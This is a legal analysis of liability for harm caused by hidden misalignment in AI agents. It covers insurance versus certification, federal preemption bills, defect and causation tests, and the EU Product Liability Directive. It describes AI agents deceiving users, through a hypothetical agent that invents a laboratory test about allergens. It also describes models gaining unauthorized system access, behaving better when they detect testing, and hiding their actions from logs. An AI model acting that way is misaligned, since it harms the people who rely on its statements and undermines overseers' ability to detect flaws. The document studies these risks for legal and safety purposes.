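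Supporters of certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil points out that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and this still works because a faulty toaster endangers the people who buy it. People harmed by a rogue AI agent often have no connection to its developer, so customers will not demand strict tests on their behalf.

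Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers inspect them. An insurer could hire the same experts as a certifier, but it would lose its own money if they were wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge which models were safe. Weil accepts that for the largest catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, since neither could cover the losses. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of catastrophic risks.

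Developers would also choose their insurers, and the cheapest would win the business. This matters less when claims arrive quickly, because an insurer that charges too little soon loses money. But a hidden flaw might cause no claims for years. During that time a lenient insurer would look better run than a strict one, and its customers could switch to another insurer before the harm appeared. An inspector that insures the developer has more reason to be careful than one paid a fee, but this advantage shrinks as the delay gets longer.

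States have begun to try certification. California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from tort suits, but it failed in 2026. A Connecticut law from this spring creates a pilot program with up to five certifiers. Their approval would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could also limit liability by overriding ("preempting") state law, the source of nearly all tort law. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules. In a memo on the Senate Commerce Committee website, opponents warned that courts treat lawsuits as regulation, so the moratorium would block wrongful-death suits over a self-driving car or a mistaken medical diagnosis. But the moratorium had an exception for laws that don't single out AI, which might have saved ordinary negligence claims. The Senate removed the moratorium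 from the bill before Congress settled what the exception meant.

Later proposals kept such an exception. Negligence law would probably survive under it because it applies to everyone, but a statute like Rhode Island's SB 358, which applies only to AI, is more vulnerable.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). It exempted general laws, as well as rules about what happens after a model's release. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect. They would probably strike down a law that companies could realistically comply with only by changing how they train models,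 even if it was presented as regulating only how people use them.

SB 358 applies to what a system does after release, and a developer can pay damages without changing how it trains its systems. But the bill is meant to make developers train their systems differently, so a court could go either way on whether it regulates training. The draft could also have made it harder for courts to treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, because claimants would want to describe the dangerous activity as training a model, which the draft would have protected from state regulation. Claimants could answer that the doctrine applies to any dangerous activity.

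Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good without a narrower override. He was most concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a much narrower override, which covers only state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reports for catastrophic risks. A law that makes developers pay for injuries does not seem to fall into any of these categories, so both negligence and SB 358 would probably survive.

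*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would instead make licensed auditors immune from suits over catastrophic harm from models they have assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury that results from an auditor's willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Victims could still sue the developer, but an auditor that carelessly missed a hidden flaw would owe them nothing. The auditor could lose its license, but it would have much less at stake than the insurer Weil wants in its place.

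| Proposal | State law it would override | Ordinary negligence suits | AI-specific liability laws such as SB 358 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific rules, for ten years | Disputed | Probably blocked |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate AI development, for three years | Probably survive | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Survive | Probably survive |
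| Cruz and Klobuchar's Senate draft, September 2026 | Laws on some AI risks | Unclear | Unclear |

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, another federal proposal, would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but according to the National Law Review, it expressly preserves general law, including the judge-made rules that make up most of tort law. The act might still override a state strict liability statute aimed at frontier catastrophes.

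The July bill's override of state law was much narrower than the June draft's, and Trahan's later revision of the FRONTIER Act would not override stronger state laws. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, so no federal AI statute prevented a state from adopting strict liability for frontier developers.

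## Can hidden misalignment be proved to be a defect?

No strict liability statute for frontier developers is in force, so a person hurt by a hidden flaw has to prove either negligence or a defect, and both are hard to prove when the system passed every test.

These rules mostly leave out purely financial loss, so the café's purchasing agent can serve as the test case only if it causes physical harm. Suppose the agent also sells the café's surplus stock. A bakery asks whether some flour is free of nuts, and the agent falsely replies that a laboratory has tested it. Someone who eats the bakery's bread has a severe allergic reaction, spends a week in hospital and sues the agent's developer. The developer had run every test in common use, and the agent was honest in all of them. Nobody knew a training method that would have removed its tendency to deceive. The agent's logs show that it invented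 the laboratory test, so the two sides disagree only about whether the developer was careless and whether the agent was defective.

### One injury, four tests

| Test | What the victim must show | If nobody knew how to train the tendency away |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken | Fails, unless some other precaution would have stopped the message |
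| Risk-utility | A reasonable alternative design, available when the developer sold the system | Fails, unless a check on the agent's messages would have been worth its cost |
| Consumer expectations | The agent was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect | Can succeed, if the court allows this test for such a complex product |
| Malfunction | Accidents like this usually come from a defect, and other causes don't fully explain it | Can succeed, if the court regards the deception as a malfunction |

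To prove negligence, a plaintiff must identify a precaution that the developer skipped, but the precaution doesn't have to be common in the industry. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. But radios were already on sale, whereas the allergic victim can't name a better training method because none existed. Courts also almost never consider whether a company should have held its product back.

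Most states judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and many require the victim to show a reasonable alternative design. The American Law Institute adopted this requirement in the Restatement (Third), its 1998 summary of products liability law. In practice, the victim hires an expert to describe a better design that was feasible at the time of sale.

The better design doesn't have to remove the tendency to deceive. Suppose 100,000 businesses use the agent, and its invented safety claims cause $5 million of injuries a year. Making owners approve every message would prevent nearly all of these injuries but take $200 of each owner's time, or $20 million in total. A second model that compares the agent's safety claims with its records would cost $20 per business, or $2 million, and prevent $3 million of injuries. The design is probably defective without the second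 model, although it can reasonably leave out the approval step. The victim could then win by proving that the second model would have caught the message about the flour, without proving why the agent lied.

The claim fails if no check available at the time of sale could have revealed the misalignment. A training method published a year later comes too late to support the claim. A rival's more honest agent would be good evidence of a better design, but if the rival ran only the same tests, nobody knows whether its agent is more honest.

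The older consumer expectations test comes from the Restatement (Second) of 1965, which made sellers liable for products more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The victim doesn't have to prove that a safer alternative design existed, and it doesn't matter what the developer knew. An ordinary consumer wouldn't expect an AI purchasing agent to make up a laboratory test, so this claim could succeed even though the flaw had no known remedy.

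Courts limit the test, though. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved it for cases in which jurors know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. A developer would argue that few jurors have such experience of AI agents, and the victim would answer that jurors need no expertise to see that the agent shouldn't lie about allergens. Expectations also fall as people learn what agents do, a weakness the test shares with Rhode Island's bill.

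In California, once a victim shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978). An AI developer would have to produce evidence that no better design was available, which is an advantage for a victim who knows nothing about how the developer trained the system.

The malfunction doctrine lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself. If a new car's steering locks on its first trip and the wreck burns, the owner doesn't have to find the broken part. The doctrine could also help when nobody can locate a flaw inside a model, but the inference is harder to draw for AI agents. Judges know from long experience that steering doesn't lock unless something is wrong with the car, and they have no such experience with AI agents. The victim must also show that other causes, such as the café's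 instructions or a false entry in the flour supplier's records, don't fully explain the accident.

A developer can often suggest a cause other than misalignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter. Both could have contributed, so a jury applying the malfunction doctrine would have to decide whether the misconfiguration fully explained the incidents.

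### When the safety goal becomes the design

Geistfeld argued in July 2026 that the malfunction doctrine, by contrast, makes AI developers pay too often. The Restatement (Third) defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer plainly intended. This definition is sensible for an airbag, which the manufacturer designs to inflate when its sensors detect certain physical signals. If the airbag does that and a passenger is still hurt, it hasn't malfunctioned.

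AI developers usually state safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any crash then departs from what the developer intended, so the developer is strictly liable for it, however good the system is. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

Suppose two developers' agents each cause 100 injuries a year, at $100,000 per injury. One developer trains its agent never to make a false claim about safety, which cuts its injuries to 10 a year. If courts treat that goal as the intended design, all 10 injuries result from malfunctions, and the developer owes $1 million. The other developer sets no such goal, so its victims must prove a design defect. If they can't, it owes nothing for the $10 million of harm its agent causes.

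The penalty comes from the difference between the two rules. If both developers were strictly liable, the careful one would owe $1 million and the careless one $10 million, so the safety training would save $9 million. Geistfeld proposes changing what counts as a malfunction. Courts would ask whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers expect, rather than whether it missed its developer's goal. Consumers who have been adequately warned don't expect a product to be free of all risk, so an injury would no longer automatically prove a malfunction. Geistfeld traces this rule to the original meaning of the 1965 Restatement, and under it victims would not need a contract with the seller.

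Geistfeld's rule has advantages for both sides in cases of hidden misalignment. Victims wouldn't need to show an alternative design or explain the flaw. Developers would be better off than under the reading Geistfeld rejects, which would make nearly every harmful deception a malfunction, because almost every developer that does alignment work intends its systems to be honest. Under Geistfeld's rule, the developer could argue that it had warned the café. A warning that the agent sometimes gets facts wrong probably wouldn't prepare anyone for an invented laboratory test. A broader warning might, but the person who ate the bread wouldn't have seen either one.

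### Dangers that nobody could have known about

Liability for a hidden danger can depend on the date at which a court judges what was knowable. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases sued manufacturers for failing to warn them. The companies answered that nobody had known of the danger to insulation workers until the 1960s. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to consider this defense. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier, and that liability for unknown dangers would encourage companies to invest in safety research.

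Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, the same court largely reversed course. Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned gray after she took an antibiotic as a small child. The court held that a manufacturer has to warn only about dangers it knew or should have known about when it sold the product, and it limited *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case. But it made the manufacturer prove that the information was not reasonably available. Most American courts now take a similar view of unknowable dangers, and European law has a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered.

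*Beshada*'s argument about research applies closely to alignment. Suppose a hidden flaw has an expected harm of $100 million, and a $20 million research program has an even chance of finding it in time for a cheap repair. Under *Beshada*, a developer that can pay in full expects to owe $100 million without the research and $50 million with it, so it does the research. Under *Feldman*, if a reasonable developer would not have done the research, the developer owes nothing for a flaw it could not have known about, so the research would cost it $20 million and save it nothing.

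Much depends on how broadly a court describes the danger. Every developer knew that agents sometimes deceive people, even though nobody knew that this one would invent a laboratory test. That general knowledge may be enough for a failure-to-warn claim, because a company can warn of a danger it doesn't know how to remove. The developer could have told cafés not to rely on the agent for allergy information. But such a warning costs almost nothing, and this claim gives the developer no reason to do alignment work once it has issued the warning.

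### What a developer could have found out

Research on auditing suggests that developers could find some hidden flaws if they searched thoroughly. In published experiments, researchers have trained a flaw or a secret goal into a model and asked other teams to find it. Teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data have often succeeded, while those that could only converse with it have done worse. These auditors knew there was probably something to find, but a developer checking its own new model does not. Researchers have also found that some models recognize when they are being tested and behave better as a result, which makes a clean test result weaker evidence that a model has no hidden flaw.

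A victim's experts might get similar access through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. They would also know which behavior to look for. But finding the flaw after the injury wouldn't prove that the developer could have found it beforehand, which would matter to a court following *Feldman*.

Developers' own documents will be important evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across many situations. It gives four arguments for this and rates each only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to be compatible with such a flaw. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected. The agent that lied about the flour would be an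 example of such situation-specific misalignment.

METR noted in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that misaligned reasoning could in theory escape the tests Anthropic used. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but its confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. That is sound evidence about risk, but a developer can't have it on the day it releases a model.

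The latest review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out in October. METR's best guess was again that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

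Both sides in a lawsuit could use documents like these. The victim would say that Anthropic had foreseen this kind of flaw. The company would say that it had searched as thoroughly as anyone knew how, and that an independent reviewer had broadly agreed with its conclusion. The company's argument is a good answer to a claim of carelessness, but a weaker one to a claim that it should have warned its customers.

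Even evidence already in a company's files can be easy to miss. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorized access and found three of the four incidents. It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August 2026 while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious. A jury could reasonably conclude either that Anthropic should have known about the fourth incident months earlier or that no sensible company would search 481 million transcripts without a specific reason.

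### What the chatbot suits have decided

The best-known ruling on whether an AI system is a product came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge held that the app was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

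Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats it as an extension of earlier social media cases, in which courts looked at how a platform's features work rather than whether software in general can be a product. An article on Mondaq says the question remained open. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and it doesn't bind other courts. Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* cautioned that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope.

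The companies settled in January 2026, so no higher court will review the ruling. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it. The court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026).

The allergic victim would have trouble with the line between design and expression, since the agent did its harm with a sentence. The victim would argue that the claim is about design because the developer's training produced an agent that lies to make a sale. The victim seems to have the better argument, since the message had no value as speech to anybody, but the court in *Garcia* didn't decide the point.

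OpenAI now faces most of the litigation. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, the National Law Review reports. In April, a federal judge let another suit over a man who killed his mother and himself proceed alongside the state cases (*OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Daily Journal, 2026). Neither decision was about whether ChatGPT is defective.

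These suits will probably do more to establish that AI systems are products than to show how a victim can prove a hidden defect. The alleged flaws are visible in the transcripts, and a jury can easily picture a better design, such as a chatbot that ends a conversation about suicide and gives a crisis line number. The closest parallel to a hidden flaw is "sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which training can produce unintentionally. But the claimants say that OpenAI rushed its safety testing, which implies that proper testing would have exposed the problem, and someone harmed by a truly latent flaw can't make that argument.

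OpenAI has also used a version of the unknowable danger argument. In a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it told the court that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This excuse is more persuasive for a stranger's plans than for the dispositions of a model the company trained.

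State governments have found a way to avoid the defect tests by suing over a company's safety claims. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints also mention agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against their users' wishes, and that Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In such a case, the state can focus on what the company said and had reason to believe, without having to find the flaw or propose a better design. A developer can reduce this risk by doing more safety work, but also by promising less. No court has yet accepted these allegations.

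### Two bills that would change the tests

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Durbin, would write all four tests into federal law in some form. It defines an AI system's design to include unexpected behaviors that emerge from training, so a developer couldn't argue that a hidden tendency to deceive was never part of the design. The bill also covers financial injury, which would help the suppliers that the café's agent cheated, but only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general could sue. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause.

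A victim could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a "defective condition" that made the system unreasonably dangerous. For careless design, the bill generally requires the victim to show a reasonable alternative design, as the Restatement (Third) does, but it also allows a jury to infer a defect from the accident. For warnings, the bill follows *Feldman* on what the developer should have known, but it requires the victim to prove that knowledge, while *Feldman* put the burden on the manufacturer.

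The defective condition claim is the most promising for hidden misalignment, because the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care. The bill doesn't define "defective condition". The phrase comes from the 1965 Restatement, so a court might apply the consumer expectations test, under which the allergic victim could win without showing an alternative design. But a court might borrow the alternative design requirement from the bill's rules on careless design, in which case the victim would probably lose.

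The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025 and has not become law. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that a December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy, which left it unclear whether the White House would support the bill.

New Jersey, whose courts decided *Beshada* and *Feldman*, is considering a stricter rule for chatbots. Assembly Bill A5607 would classify them as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill covers both general-purpose chatbots and companion apps, and it applies to distributors as well as developers.

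If courts read the duty literally, a user hurt by a hidden flaw would not need to prove carelessness or a better design. But the duty is owed to users, which excludes the person who ate the bread and most of the people a deceptive agent is likely to harm. A committee approved the bill on October 19, 2026, by five votes to one with one abstention, and as of mid-November a second committee had yet to consider it.

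## Can the harm be traced to the misalignment and to one company?

Suppose a court accepts that the café's purchasing agent was defective because it lies about allergens. The person who ate the bakery's bread still has to connect that defect to a week in hospital, and to a company that must pay. Three things may be in dispute:

- Did the agent's message cause the allergic reaction? The nuts might have come from the bakery's own kitchen.
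- Did misalignment cause the message? The café might have told the agent to say whatever would sell the flour, a bug might have mixed up two suppliers' records, or an outsider might have tricked the agent.
- Would the developer have prevented the message if it had done the alignment work it skipped?

| Rule | Must the victim show that the agent's act caused the harm? | That a flaw in the agent caused the act? | That the missing work would have prevented it? |
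|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | Usually, as a step toward proving the next point | Yes |
| Products liability, alternative design required | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the alternative design |
| Products liability, no alternative design required | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strict liability for frontier AI | Yes | Yes, because the harm must come from what makes the activity dangerous | No |

Strict liability removes only the question of whether the work the developer failed to do would have prevented the harm. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that under strict products liability, a victim must still prove that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer's conduct did.

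Suppose a developer skipped an audit that had a 50% chance of finding its agent's hidden tendency to lie, and repairing the flaw would have stopped 70% of the lies. The chance that the audit would have prevented a particular lie is 35%. American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so the victim of that lie would lose a negligence suit even after proving that the developer was careless.

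Strict liability does nothing for a victim who can't show that an AI agent was involved, or that the agent's own disposition produced the lie. (Rhode Island's bill would replace the inquiry into the agent's disposition with one into what the user and any intermediary intended or could have foreseen.)

### What evidence a victim could use

Activity logs are the best evidence of what the agent did. They can show that it sent the message about the flour without ever opening a laboratory report. They are worse at showing why it acted as it did, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer. They may also be least reliable when the misalignment is most serious, since a deceptive agent may try to hide what it did, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

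Repeated runs can help explain why the agent lied. An expert can give a copy of the model the same records and the same question a thousand times, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Suppose the agent invents a laboratory test in 30 of those runs, but in only 24 when the expert removes the café's instruction to sell everything by Friday. The instruction explains only about a fifth of the lies. If a rival's agent invents a test once in a thousand runs, the victim has good evidence that the cause is in this model.

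The same method can test whether the honesty training the developer skipped would have prevented the lie. If the developer retrains a copy with that training, and the copy lies in 12 runs instead of 30, the training would have prevented about 60% of the lies. The victim can then argue that it would probably have prevented this one.

For these experiments, the expert needs the exact version of the model, which the developer may have retired, and a faithful copy of everything the agent could see and do. The model may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Rare behavior takes many runs to reproduce. If a model lies once in 100,000 runs, the expert needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the lie, which is affordable for a short message but not for an agent that works for days.

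Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, might distinguish a lie from a mistake. An expert could look for signs that the model represented the claim about the flour as false while making it. But courts have little experience with such evidence, and US federal judges must exclude expert testimony if they find its methods unreliable.

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it can show | Main weakness |
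|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The deployer, or whoever hosts the agent | What the agent did and what information it had | Says little about why, and a deceptive agent might alter it |
| Repeated runs | The developer, or anyone if the model is downloadable | Whether the behavior comes from the model or the instructions | Needs the exact version and a realistic setting |
| Internal test records | The developer | Whether the behavior appeared before release, and which remedies worked | Developers have reasons not to keep them |
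| Interpretability findings | Mostly the developer | Whether the model was mistaken or deceptive | Experts may disagree about what the findings mean |

A victim who can't get the developer's records will struggle to prove anything except what the agent did. In American courts, discovery gives access to much of this evidence, but only after the suit has survived a motion to dismiss.

### When the chance is below one half

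Herbosch thinks scholars exaggerate the difficulty of proving causation. AI developers can foresee the general kind of harm their systems cause, which is usually all the law requires, and judges have faced similar uncertainty in medical malpractice. When a doctor diagnoses cancer late, nobody can be sure whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved the patient. Some American courts therefore compensate the patient for the lost chance of recovery.

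Suppose the agent's lies injure 100 people, who each lose $50,000. The training that the developer skipped would have prevented 40% of the injuries, but nobody can tell which ones. If each victim must show that the training would probably have prevented their injury, all 100 claims fail, and the developer pays nothing for the $2 million of harm its omission caused. If the training would have prevented 60% of the injuries, all 100 claims succeed, and the developer pays $5 million even though its omission caused only $3 million of harm. Compensation for the lost chance gives each victim 40% or 60% of their loss, so the developer pays for exactly the harm its omission caused.

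The comparison with lost chances in medicine is weaker for hidden misalignment. Doctors can estimate a lost chance from the records of thousands of earlier patients, but nobody has such records for a new alignment technique. A developer could produce them, but only by retraining the model repeatedly for that purpose. Herbosch also limits the analysis to AI that performs specific tasks, and most of the examples involve errors, which are an easier problem than a system that conceals what it did.

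Courts have mostly kept the lost-chance doctrine within medicine, so Herbosch expects people harmed by AI in other settings to struggle to recover damages. One remedy is to extend the doctrine, and another is to make the developer disprove causation. Shifting the burden does not change the outcome when good evidence shows a 40% chance that better work would have prevented the injury, because the developer can show that the injury would probably have happened anyway. The shift matters when the chance is unknown. A developer that expects to lose such cases has a reason to keep detailed logs and run experiments to estimate the chance. Herbosch's alternative is to treat inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, which would often make the developer strictly liable and remove the question of what better work would have achieved.

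### Developer, fine-tuner, deployer and user

Several companies may have shaped a model's behavior by the time it causes harm. Suppose a software firm buys access to a developer's model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on sales conversations, and sells the result to a café as a purchasing agent. If the agent causes harm, the developer can blame the sales conversations, the software firm can blame the original model, and both can blame the café's instructions.

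Running the original and fine-tuned models on the same task can separate some of these causes. If the original lies in 2 of 1,000 runs and the fine-tuned version lies in 30, the software firm caused most of the harm. But fine-tuning might bring out a disposition already present in the original, in which case both companies contributed, and no experiment can determine how a jury should divide the blame.

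A careless party is usually still liable when its carelessness made someone else's later wrong foreseeable. Herbosch notes that Tesla blamed a driver after a crash involving one of its partly automated cars, but doubts that such defenses will matter much in AI cases. Accepting them readily would also be bad policy, since developers would then design agents to make deployers look careless instead of reducing the harm. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a US jury for the first time held a carmaker liable for a crash involving its driver-assistance system, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver.

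The same reasoning applies to foreseeable misuse. If the café tells its agent to say anything that sells, the developer can hardly call this unforeseeable, because shopkeepers have long said such things to salespeople. If an outsider hides instructions in an email that trick the agent into calling the flour nut-free, the developer might still be careless for not protecting the agent against a known kind of attack. But this is a security failure, and paying damages for it teaches the developer little about alignment.

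Victims often avoid this question by suing the deployer. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that the airline would refund part of a full-price ticket bought after a death in his family. A Canadian tribunal ruled in Moffatt's favor in 2024, holding the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether or not it came from a chatbot. Nobody had to show why the chatbot was wrong. This helps victims, but it gives the developer a reason to fix the model only if the deployer can recover the money from the developer or threatens to switch to a rival.

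### Models that anyone can download

Harm is hardest to trace when a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. The developer then has no logs of what the model does, can't correct or withdraw other people's copies, and may never learn who has them. Someone can fine-tune away the safeguards in private and run the modified model on a rented server.

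*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models. If the chatbot gives false health information, the company that deployed it is the clearer target for a lawsuit. The American developer's responsibility is unsettled, and a patient would also face the difficulty of suing across borders.

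Downloadable weights have one advantage for victims, whose experts can run the original model as often as they like and examine its internal workings without the developer's permission. The experts can then check whether the model had the bad disposition before anyone modified it, though they may still not know who ran it. The developer of a hosted model knows which customer was using it, but outsiders can learn much less about the model.

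If a stranger trained a sound model to lie, its developer has a good defense to a claim of misalignment. The plaintiff's remaining claim is that the developer should have foreseen the modification and not published the weights, but courts rarely consider that argument in negligence cases.

### When nobody knows whose model it was

Courts have sometimes let victims sue without identifying who hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward Charles Summers at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his, and since neither could, both were liable.

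The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumors that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she couldn't tell which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it couldn't have made those pills.

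Suppose an unidentified agent breaks into a clinic's computers, changes patients' doses and does $10 million of harm, and investigators can narrow the source to three developers' models. Under the market-share rule from *Sindell*, developers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would owe $5 million, $3 million and $2 million. But the companies in *Sindell* made DES to the same formula, so their pills were equally dangerous. One developer's model may be much more likely to attack a clinic than another's, and a developer charged by market share gains little from making its own model safer.

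Courts could weight the shares by how often each model misbehaves in tests. If the two larger developers' models attack the clinic in 1 of 1,000 test runs and the smallest developer's model does so in 10, the smallest would owe about $7.1 million and the others about $1.8 million and $1.1 million. Alignment work would then reduce a developer's liability. This approach requires tests that reveal the disposition, which are easier to design after the attack, when testers know what to look for. But many states have rejected market-share liability, and courts that accept it have rarely applied it to products other than DES.

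### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union will soon make several of these links easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but the directive defines it as one, and its preamble expressly includes AI systems.

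A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim doesn't need to show that the manufacturer was careless or that a safer design was possible. Courts must consider, among other things, a product's ability to keep learning after release.

Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. Article 10 then adds presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

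- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
- It presumes that the defect caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typical of that defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point in question is likely.

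The rule on typical harm helps the bread eater. Once the court finds that the agent is defective because it lies about allergens, an allergic reaction is the harm one would expect, so the developer would have to prove that the café's instructions or the bakery's kitchen was to blame. The rule on excessive difficulty may matter even more in countries where civil courts require near certainty. Herbosch puts the standard of proof in some legal systems near 90%, far above the American one.

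But the presumptions don't help a victim identify the company. A victim who never learns that an AI agent sent the message has nobody to sue, and the Directive contains no market-share rule. It allows countries to pay victims from compensation schemes when no company is liable or the liable one is insolvent.

Where the companies are known, the Directive can make the firm that sells the agent under its own name and the developer of a defective model inside it each liable for the full amount, and a third party's wrongdoing doesn't reduce what they owe the victim. The developer isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the seller's design or instructions. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control is also liable as a manufacturer, unless the defect lies in a part that the modification didn't affect. That exception is easier to apply to a machine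 with a new motor than to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change behavior throughout the model.

Some downloadable models are exempt. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but it still covers software that a company gives away in the course of business. BVMed (2026), a German medical technology association, explains that Germany's draft law counted AI systems as products but not pure source code. Model weights are not source code in the usual sense, so a court may have to decide whether they count as products.

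The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that if a customer's AI agent spends money badly, the seller owes the customer nothing under the Directive. The suppliers that the café's agent cheated couldn't use the Directive either.

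### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A developer can still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This defense is narrower than the American rule in *Feldman*. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's highest court held that the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the industry's usual practice. A published auditing method that would have exposed the flaw could therefore defeat the defense even if no developer was using the method.

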